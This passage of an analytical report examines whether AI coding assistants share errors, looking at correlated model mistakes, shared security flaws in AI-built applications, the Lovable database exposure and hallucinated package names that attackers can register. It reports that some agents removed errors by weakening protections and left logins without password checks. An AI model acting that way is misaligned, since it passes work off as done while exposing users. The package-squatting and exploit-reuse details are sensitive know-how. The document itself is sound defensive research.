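Organisations have also begun to replace whole products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. However, purchased software's share of US investment has grown.

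Malo and colleagues include checking, maintenance and the expected cost of failures in the cost of building software. A software company spreads those costs over all its customers, while an organisation that builds its own tool bears them alone. AI could make upkeep cheaper too, because an owner can ask a newer model to review old code. But the owner has to know there is something to review, and someone who asked for a login page may not realise that the agent wrote its own password system instead of using an existing one.

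## Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Claude Code and Codex often pick different tools, but they may still make the same mistakes. For example, they could choose different databases but both leave the lockout off a login page. Having several suppliers protects people only if the suppliers' mistakes differ. In the earlier example, using four models with unrelated faults halved the yearly variation in failures, while using four with the same faults did not reduce it.

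### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models agree more often as they improve, even if their errors are unrelated, because they give the same answer whenever both are right. Their rate of agreement is therefore a misleading measure of whether they make the same mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, two models with unrelated errors agree on about 90% of questions if each is 95% accurate, and on 52% if each is 60% accurate.

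To find the error correlation of two models, researchers mark each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculate the correlation between the two lists. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they should both fail on about 10 of the same questions. If they both fail on 55, the correlation is 0.5, and if they fail on the same 100, it is 1.

Another measure takes the questions both models got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. Shared errors matter because they can let an attacker reuse an exploit. If one model leaves out the lockout and another stores passwords in plain text, both models' users have a flawed login page, but an attacker needs two methods. If both models leave out the lockout, one method may be enough.

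### Tests outside programming

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Helm, run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picking.

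Models from the same company had more errors in common, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Two very accurate models from different companies tended to share more errors than two models of average accuracy from the same company. However, it is easy to exceed the overlap expected from random picking, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, and averaged 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models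 had probably seen in training. Citing earlier research, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If two people forecast coin tosses, and their estimates stray from 50% by about 20 points in unrelated directions, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86 simply because they are forecasting the same tosses. The Metaculus events were easier to predict than coin tosses. On the filtered questions, the site's human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for the models, so bad luck probably explains less than half of the models' error. The human forecasters may also have had fresher news.

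Newer models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.56. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other. The correlation between a leading model and a small downloadable one was only 0.07, partly because the small models made many more mistakes of their own.

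### How many independent models are there really?

A correlation is easier to interpret as an effective number of independent sources, meaning the number of unrelated models that would spread the risk as well as the *k* models people actually use. This number follows from the earlier formula for the variance of the number of failures. Dividing the number of failures by *k* gives the share of models that fail, which has the variance

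p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For *m* unrelated models, *r* is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same derivation to repeated answers from language models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the result has this simple meaning only if all the models' errors have the same variance, which for right-or-wrong answers usually means that the models have similar error rates.

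With Spiro's correlation of 0.78, three models count as 3/2.56, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a hundred models with this correlation would count as less than 1.3.

The largest panel in the table below is from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, for example whether one follows from the other.

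| Study | Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective number | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli | Relating two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

None of these tasks is programming, so the effective numbers only illustrate what might happen with code. Suppose three equally popular models serve the 1,000 firms, and all the firms on a given model fail together. If the models' faults were unrelated, the standard deviation would be about 57 failures a year, compared with 99 for a single model. If the faults had a correlation of 0.78, it would be about 92.

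*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and calculated that they counted as about 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure is based on all the models' answers rather than only their errors, so agreeing on a correct answer also makes the models look less independent.

More variety can also mean lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

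### Do they write the same flaws?

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three office scripts, one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 45 flaws, which fell into 17 types after it removed duplicates. Nine types appeared in code from all three assistants, and only three were unique to one. For instance, all three email scripts could be attacked through the data in the recipient list.

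The study is small, with one attempt at each script. The researchers told Claude Code to list no more than five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five every time, so the similar totals for the three assistants mean little. Microsoft has long used OpenAI's models in Copilot, so Copilot and ChatGPT may not be separate sources.

Knight and Leveson ran a stricter test with students, checking whether their programs failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gave the same specification to five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

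The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points are almost in a line. The published totals are exactly what they would be if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Changing the agent or the programming language often did not prevent the mistake. But none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed on any input, so the choice of supplier did matter, although the acceptance tests could not have shown this.

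A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures. The vote could not correct the shared shortcut when two of the three programs used it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, covering 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. After the researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, about two-thirds of the remaining pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs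 came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rival models therefore provide some diversity in code, but far less than they would if they failed independently.

The stronger models in this test failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors. The type of task may explain the difference, since there are far more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question. Nogueira and colleagues also used mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, so their result may not hold for the best current ones.

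The overlap between models also depends on the type of mistake. For example, models sometimes refer to code that doesn't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) tested this in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of invented modules (named sections of code) came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items.

### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

Different models might still protect users if one reviewed the other's code. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set up teams in which one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The writer revised the code over five rounds. They used 280 security-related requests and checked the results with CodeQL, an automatic scanner.

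Review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But among the programs reviewers rated ready to use, some types of flaw became more common from round to round. Two of these appeared with several models. One was sending visitors to another web address without checking where it leads, which helps criminals disguise links to fake sites. The other was copying a visitor's text into a log without cleaning it, which lets an attacker forge entries.

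At first, all the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers then tested all six ways of having one of three models write and another review, and the shared flaws persisted. This is a reason not to rely on a second model as a safety check, but the teams used models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The result also depends on the scanner, CodeQL. If it raises false alarms about a harmless pattern, every model will seem to make the same mistake.

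*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors are also an easier test of independence than a model's own mistakes, because a reviewer may notice a planted error and still miss one that it would have made itself.

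A second model's review can also break working programs. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs that Codex had written with GPT-5.5, and it fixed 26 failing programs but broke 5 that worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13.

### Shared faults or hard questions?

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current coding agents on 280 series of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the one before. On average, an agent completed about half of the series. If the agents had succeeded and failed independently, all ten would be expected to fail the same series less than once. They all failed about 45 series and all completed about 45 others. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the difficulty of particular requests, not to a fault that the agents share.

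*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* argues that much of the evidence for shared errors has this problem. It reanalyses data from the study by Kim and colleagues, and Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. To illustrate the argument, suppose two models answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Neither model misses an easy question, and each misses 60% of the hard ones at random, so each is wrong on 30 of the 100.

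A researcher who looks only at those totals would expect both models to be wrong on the same question 9 times (30% of 30). But all the errors fall on the 50 hard questions, so this happens about 18 times (60% of 60% of 50). The error correlation is 0.43, although the models have no fault in common. If the researcher compares them on the hard questions alone, the correlation disappears.

When the paper allowed for difficulty in this way, the correlations on Helm shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. The paper also proves that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance what to count as ordinary difficulty.

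The choice of models can also hide real similarity. Suppose most models answer ten of the questions correctly, but every model from one company gets them wrong because of the same bad training data. If the researcher tests only that company's models, the ten questions look hard, and the shared fault shows up only when the researcher adds models that get them right. This may have happened on Helm, whose models may be too similar for their shared faults to show up, but the paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct. On the more varied Hugging Face data, some correlation remained, and the models fell into groups that largely matched their developers and model families.

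The objection weakens the Helm result of Kim and colleagues most directly. It also applies to Spiro's correlations, because some events are harder to foresee than others, and to Kahn and Hastings's comparison of office scripts. Each assistant's scripts had between 12 and 14 of the 17 types of flaw. If each assistant's flaws were a random selection from those 17, about eight types would appear in all three assistants' scripts, which is close to the nine that did. But the list includes only flaws that Claude Code found, and nobody knows how many types were possible. If there were 50, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all three by chance, and an overlap of nine would be remarkable.

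*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives another reason for caution about multiple-choice tests. Across 24 models, the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which has no obvious counterpart in code. The pattern also depended on one small model.

Other findings hold up better when question difficulty is taken into account. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the average correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. In Kohli's tests, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. However, Hossain and colleagues judged difficulty by the errors of small models, and Kohli by how much people disagreed. Neither measure would detect a question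 that is hard only for the strongest models.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also adjusted for difficulty and found large differences between pairs of models. One group of models still had an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.09. An average across many models can therefore be a poor guide to whether two particular models will fail together.

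The cause of a shared mistake makes little difference to the immediate danger. If every model leaves the lockout off a login page because users rarely ask for one, the pages are as easy to attack as if the models had learned the omission from the same source. The cause matters more for judging whether AI has increased the risk and what would reduce it. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other on hard problems, as Knight and Leveson's students did, so some shared failures would have happened without AI. A model trained on different data might avoid a mistake that comes from shared training data, but it would probably still struggle with a problem that is hard for everyone.

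## Do the same security flaws recur across unrelated software?

In laboratory tests, different models often make the same types of mistake. Kahn and Hastings, for example, got email scripts with the same flaw from three assistants. For such flaws to cause a common failure, they must also reach software that people use, and there must be a reusable exploit, meaning one attack that works on many copies of them. Security experts keep a public list of general types of security flaw, called weakness classes, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Two programs can have flaws in the same weakness class without being open to the same attack.

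### One flaw written twice

Two online shops might both check that a visitor has logged in before showing an invoice, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Any customer could then open other customers' invoices. This class of weakness is called broken access control.

If both shops run the same code, their invoice pages have the same address after the shop's name, and their invoices are numbered in the same way. An attacker who can collect invoices from one shop only has to change the shop's name to collect them from the other. Suppose instead that the second shop's code came from a separate request, and that its page has a different address, identifies invoices by a code instead of a number, and opens only for people who have placed an order. The attacker then has to find the page, place an order, learn how the invoice codes work and rewrite the program that collects the invoices.

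Knowing what to look for still saves a lot of work. Suppose finding a flaw from scratch takes 40 hours per site, adapting a known attack to differently written code takes two, and reusing that attack unchanged takes almost none.

| What 240 flawed sites have in common | Attacker's work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,600 hours |
| A weakness class | about 520 hours |
| An identical flaw | about 40 hours |

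With these invented figures, a shared weakness class gives the attacker most of the time saving. But the work takes three months instead of a week, and some owners may notice in that time. If a language model could cut the two hours to a few minutes, the difference would almost disappear.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) lists the four degrees of similarity that researchers use to classify copied code: exact copies, copies with new names, copies with some statements changed, and differently written code that does the same job. These degrees are an imperfect guide to whether an attack on one program will work on another, because someone attacking a website usually sees only its pages and so is affected by a moved page but not by a renamed variable. Two programs with no code in common can also be vulnerable to the same attack if both rely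 on the same outside service.

Kordonsky and colleagues tested how well an outsider can predict a program's security flaws from its visible features. For each of six models, they built a table linking features such as a login or a payment form to the flaws that scanners had found in the code behind them. They then used it to predict flaws in new programs from the same model. At least one prediction matched a scanner alert in 69% of the new programs with one scanner and 73% with another. Guessing the same number of flaws at random succeeded in 10% and 20% of programs, respectively.

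With one of the scanners, the share of flaws predicted fell by about a quarter when the table came from another model. Much of the pattern therefore seems to be shared by several models. The tables predict weakness classes, so an attacker would still have to confirm each flaw and work out how to exploit it.

### Looking for AI-written code in popular projects

Researchers looking for repeated flaws outside the laboratory first have to know which code AI wrote. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify it from the code itself. They collected file changes from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities.

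Their detector combines five programs built to recognise AI-written text. The most cautious program checks each file first and labels it AI-written if its confidence is above 90%. Otherwise, the detector averages the scores from all five programs, counting the cautious one's score twice, and uses the result to label the file. The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before AI writing tools existed, and files written by 11 language models. It labelled 71.8% of the files correctly.

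That is a high error rate for measuring how common AI-written code is. The detector recognised 72% of the AI-written files, but the published figures imply that it also labelled about 29% of the human-written ones as AI. It would therefore report 29% AI-written code in a project where nobody had used AI. The usual correction for such errors is

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

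The next table applies it to some of the study's results.

| Files | Labelled AI-written | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | about 39% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | about 23% |
| Core program logic | 34.5% | about 13% |
| Java | 25.4% | none |
| Tests | 22.3% | none |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | none |

The corrected figures are rough, because the false-alarm rate probably varies with the type of file. That rate must be well below 29% for configuration files, or the detector would have labelled more of them. But the study's figures for 2022 also suggest many false alarms. By one of its measures, AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout that year, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November.

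The abstract says that AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation and the code that connects other parts, while people still write most core logic and security-critical settings. The results only partly support this. Configuration files did have the lowest share of AI-written code, but the detector labelled more core logic than tests as AI-written.

Wang and colleagues also state in the abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, apparently because the projects used the same models. This would be the best available evidence that assistants spread flaws that one exploit could target in many projects, but the paper gives no count of these templates and describes no method for matching code between projects.

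Its detailed results are about classes of weakness instead. The detector attributed to AI 50.7% of the samples with one type of output-handling flaw and 43.1% of those with one type of weak cryptography. Both shares are well above the detector's false-alarm rate, so models may really be prone to these mistakes. The share for all the vulnerabilities together was below 25%, which is less than the detector would be expected to report if people had written all the code. The paper concludes in one part that AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes, and in another part the opposite.

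Flaws can also recur without AI, because programmers have long copied vulnerable code from one project to another. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a tool that searches for such copies. Its developers sent 400 fixes to 284 projects, and 75 were accepted. To show that assistants have made the problem worse, a study would have to find more repetition than this ordinary copying produces.

### Code that names its author

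Comments and signatures that credit an AI tool identify AI-written code more reliably than guesses from style, but many people leave them out. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments with phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and ran a scanner on 7,703 files. The scanner found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of them. In the rest, it found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, an average of between four and five per file.

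The study did not compare these files with human-written ones. More than 90% of them came from ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to today's coding agents. Newer models still write flawed code when the task makes flaws likely. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave Claude models 26 tasks associated with nine common weakness classes, and only 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8 had no scanner alerts.

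Whole applications look much less secure than single files. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. They included an application only if AI had made the first change and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. They then chose 200 at random from the 984 live web applications.

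Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates and two authors checked the rest by hand, which left 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, and 64% had broken access control, as the invoice pages did.

Application size and audit method help explain the jump from 12% of files to 91% of applications. The typical application in the full collection has more than 8,000 lines of code, which leaves many places for a flaw, and the audited group had about one flaw per 2,400 lines. The audits also looked for missing checks, which scanners can overlook. A comparison group of small applications built by people would have been useful, because people may leave out the same checks.

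Deng and colleagues traced how each flaw arose and found ways the same class of weakness can recur without any copying. In 174 cases, the application had been designed for a demonstration, for example with pretend encryption. In 110, the agent added a protection in one place and left other places open. In another 100, the agent removed an error by weakening a protection. One application's login code let in anyone who gave a registered email address, and had a note to add a password check later.

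Nearly two-thirds of the flaws arose because the agent or the user did not recognise a security requirement. Many people could have the same problem, but the resulting flaws may differ in every detail that matters to an attacker. The study did not test whether an attack on one application would work on another.

### Published vulnerabilities with an AI signature

Researchers at Georgia Tech instead start with flaws that someone has already reported and fixed. They trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, then check that change for an AI tool's signature, such as a line that lists Claude as co-author. A language model then checks whether the change caused the flaw.

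Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such vulnerabilities by 24 March 2026, from 46,831 security notices. Only 24% of the notices included a fix that the researchers could trace, and the 78 cases were about 0.7% of those notices. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, which uses a lower total of 74, reports about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March.

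The research group calls its numbers a strict lower bound because they leave out AI-written code without a signature. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the list is a poor guide to which assistant is safest. The rise in early 2026 could reflect more flaws, more use of agents or more signed changes. The list has no comparable rate for human-written code.

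Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, argues that an attacker who finds a flawed pattern in one AI-written program can search for it in thousands of others. The list provides little evidence for this so far. Of the ten recent entries the site displayed in March, five concerned one program, the AI agent OpenClaw, and no two described the same flaw in different projects. The other five ranged from a faulty administrator login to a file that exhausts a computer's memory when opened.

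However, the Georgia Tech count would probably miss the problem even if it were common, because vulnerability databases mostly cover software that many people install. A small firm's own login page rarely gets an entry, so a thousand such pages could have the same flaw without changing the count.

### What agents leave out when nobody asks

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) found that two companies' agents left out several of the same protections. They gave each agent six consecutive requests to extend a small web application, covering accounts, file uploads, search, administrator controls, messages from an outside service, and preparation for public use. The requests described the features and left most security choices open. Each agent worked three times on each of two starter projects, one in Python and one in JavaScript, which gave 12 finished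 applications.

They then ran 33 attack tests on each one, 25 for protections that the requests had specified and eight for protections that nobody had asked for.

| Unrequested protection | Applications that had it |
|---|---|
| Keeping file access inside the intended folder | 12 of 12 |
| Hiding which email addresses have accounts | 12 of 12 |
| Rejecting a one-letter password | 3 of 12 |
| Slowing down repeated login attempts | 0 of 12 |
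| Browser security headers (instructions that block some attacks) | 0 of 12 |

The login pages that Singh and colleagues tested also lacked a limit on login attempts, so the omission has appeared in separate experiments with different requests. But many businesses limit login attempts with a separate service in front of the website. Ong and Vikati point out that their result shows only what the agents put in the application itself.

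Claude Code and Codex met the specified requirements at similar rates, 84.7% and 83.3%. The starter project made a much larger difference. Scores were 92% to 96% for the Python project and averaged 73% to 75% for the JavaScript one, where single runs ranged from 56% to 92%. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI, the Python project's framework, supplies automatically. Firms that use different agents but the same framework may therefore share more flaws than firms that use the same agent.

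Claude Code and Codex built some protections differently. Claude Code always installed an outside library to scramble passwords, while Codex used the programming language's built-in functions. Both methods are sound. Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens in two of its six runs, whereas Claude Code always used a library.

The same test scripts could run on all 12 applications because the requests specified the page addresses and data field names. Real users seldom do that, so an attacker would have to adapt the scripts to each site. The test is therefore better evidence of a shared type of weakness than of a reusable exploit. It also suggests that scanner-based studies may undercount omissions, because Ong and Vikati's scanners found nothing in any of the applications.

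### One service, many open databases

Lovable provides the clearest documented case of a flaw that is both shared and easy to reuse. Its applications run mostly in the visitor's browser, which requests data directly from a hosted database using a key that any visitor can read. This is safe only if the database has rules, known as row-level security, that limit which rows each visitor may see or change.

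In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer reports that on 20 March 2025 he and at least one colleague found that many Lovable applications lacked adequate rules to stop strangers from reading private data or adding false records. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* reports that Palmer's scan found 303 unprotected access points in 170 projects. Superblocks sells a competing product, but the official record of the flaw also describes it as affecting the sites that Lovable generates.

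Although these applications had different owners, purposes and designs, an attacker could use nearly the same method on all of them because they sent requests to the same type of database in the same format. For each site, the attacker mainly had to learn the names of its tables. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack.

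Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the company argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Customers do know best which data should be private. A shop's product list has to be public, for example, but its shoppers' addresses should not be. But people who use such a service because they can't program are unlikely to know that rules for data access exist, and Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* attributes the flaw to inadequate default rules.

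This also makes the flaw harder to correct than a fault in ordinary shared software. Lovable can give new applications stricter rules, but somebody has to decide the right rules for each existing one. The number of applications also keeps growing. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's figures of more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

The Lovable case falls between a shared component and shared advice. Customers received separate applications, but Lovable chose the design and the database service for all of them. Somebody could therefore name the source, publish a warning and search for affected sites. If the same rules had been missing from applications built with several general-purpose assistants, the connection between the cases would have been much harder to see.

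### Tracing an attack back to the advice

None of these studies or records documents a mass attack on a flaw that spread through assistants' advice. For the Lovable flaw, CISA's June 2025 assessment recorded only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. Attackers may have exploited the flaw later, and the field studies up to late 2026 checked for flaws rather than break-ins.

Such an attack would be hard to attribute. Investigators would first have to notice that break-ins at unconnected firms used the same flaw. They would then need to show that an assistant wrote the code, which is difficult because most firms' code is private. *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that even in public code, whether an agent leaves a signature depends on its settings. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that a search using only one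 type of clue can undercount Claude Code's contributions by a factor of up to 30.

Agents also have recognisable habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports that a program identified which of five agents had proposed a change with a score of 97.2%, on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, the program only had to choose among those five, and it used the agents' descriptions of their changes, which an investigator looking at a hacked website would not have.

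Even when an assistant is known to have written flawed code, the flaw may have come from the surrounding project rather than from the model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how agents imitate insecure code already in a project. It isolates this effect by giving an agent the same task in versions of a project that differ only in how secure the related code is. If two firms started from the same flawed template, their agents could repeat its mistake even if they ran on different models.

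Finally, a person might have made the same mistake without AI help. In the census, changes by AI agents came before human bug fixes less often than chance would predict, which is evidence against agents being unusually error-prone. But the census covers all bugs, not just security flaws, and agents may have fixed some of their own mistakes.

A slow series of break-ins could therefore have happened already without anyone connecting it to assistants. An outbreak as fast as Slammer would be hard to miss, even if nobody could explain it at first, because thousands of sites would fail within an hour.

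## Can attackers exploit advice that many people receive?

An attacker who can predict or alter an assistant's advice does not have to search for victims, because people who follow the advice download the harmful file themselves. A firewall that blocks incoming connections offers little protection when the request comes from an employee's own computer.

Researchers have studied this kind of attack most closely for software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register an unused name on either registry, and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so a person who follows the advice may give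 control of their computer to whoever registered the name.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

Suppose that 1,000 firms ask an assistant for code and 50 of the replies recommend a package that doesn't exist. If all 50 names are different, an attacker who registers one of them can reach at most one firm, and has no way of knowing which name to register. If 40 of the 50 replies contain the same name, one registration can reach 40 firms, even though the rate of invented packages is still 5%.

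The number of people an attacker can catch with one package name is roughly the number who make a similar request, multiplied by the chance that the reply contains that name and by the share who install the package without checking it. More people make similar requests when an assistant is popular, and the name is more likely to appear in each reply when the model tends to repeat the same suggestions.

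In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, published at USENIX Security in 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist and how often the same invented names recur. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They identified the packages the code needed by reading the install commands in the replies and by asking the models, as a user might after getting an error message.

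Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for freely downloadable ones. The invented packages had 205,474 different names, so each name appeared only about twice on average.

The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and sent each one ten more times. For 43% of the requests, the same invented name came back all ten times, and for 39% it never came back. Models therefore repeat many invented names consistently enough that an attacker could discover them in advance. However, the test repeated each request word for word, and real users phrase things differently.

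Variety would have given some protection in 2024, because 81% of the invented names came from only one of the models.

### What newer models invent

In April 2026, Churilov sent the same requests to five newer models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024. Unlike earlier downloadable models, the one from DeepSeek was not much worse than the others.

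Commercial models may still have made progress. The two studies' rates are not strictly comparable, because Churilov took package names directly from the code and did not ask the models to list them. The OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, was small, and none of the five models could look up a package before recommending it, as many coding agents now can.

Small differences in counting can also change the result considerably. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small. In one comparison, the average rate of invention was 24.7%, but it rose to 32.3% when modules that come with the programming language were not excluded. Churilov's paper corrected a similar mistake. An earlier version reported 127 names that all five models had invented, but a check against the live registries cut the list to 104.

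Those 104 names matter most for failures shared across models, because an attacker who registers one could reach users of all five. They also came up more often than the other names in the published totals.

| | Invented by all five models | Other invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Different names | 104 | 2,178 |
| Total mentions | 2,699 | 3,664 |
| Mentions per name | 26 | 1.7 |

Fewer than 5% of the package names made up 42% of the mentions. Switching to another company's model gives no protection against these names, and retraining one company's model would not stop the others from recommending them. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from the same tutorials, which call a real package by the wrong name.

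Attackers cannot register all 104 names. Four belong to a part of npm reserved for one organisation, and PyPI's security staff said their rules left only 41 names on the earlier, longer list open to outsiders. Each name is also fairly rare, appearing on average about once in 7,700 replies, so a million similar requests would produce about 130 mentions of it. However, the test requests covered thousands of topics, and a name associated with a very common task could come up far more often.

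### Have attackers used the invented names?

Churilov's list of names became public by accident on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until November, which made it possible to test whether attackers would use it. In about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1% of each group. The groups were small, so the test would have detected only a large effect, but there was clearly no rush to register the published names.

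One of the 25 new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had carried malware before the test began. The registries had removed that malware, but an attacker can register any of the names that the registries have not blocked.

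In a well-documented case reported in January 2026, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found 237 GitHub repositories with instructions for AI agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. The invented name blends those of two real packages. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered it before an attacker could.

All the copies came from one set of 47 AI-written "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a type of task. After the usual first-day downloads by automatic scanners, the empty package still got one to four downloads a day, probably from agents that were following the instructions. The case did no harm, and none of the repositories was major. But the name spread because people copied a single mistake, so an invented name can reach many people without any model repeating it.

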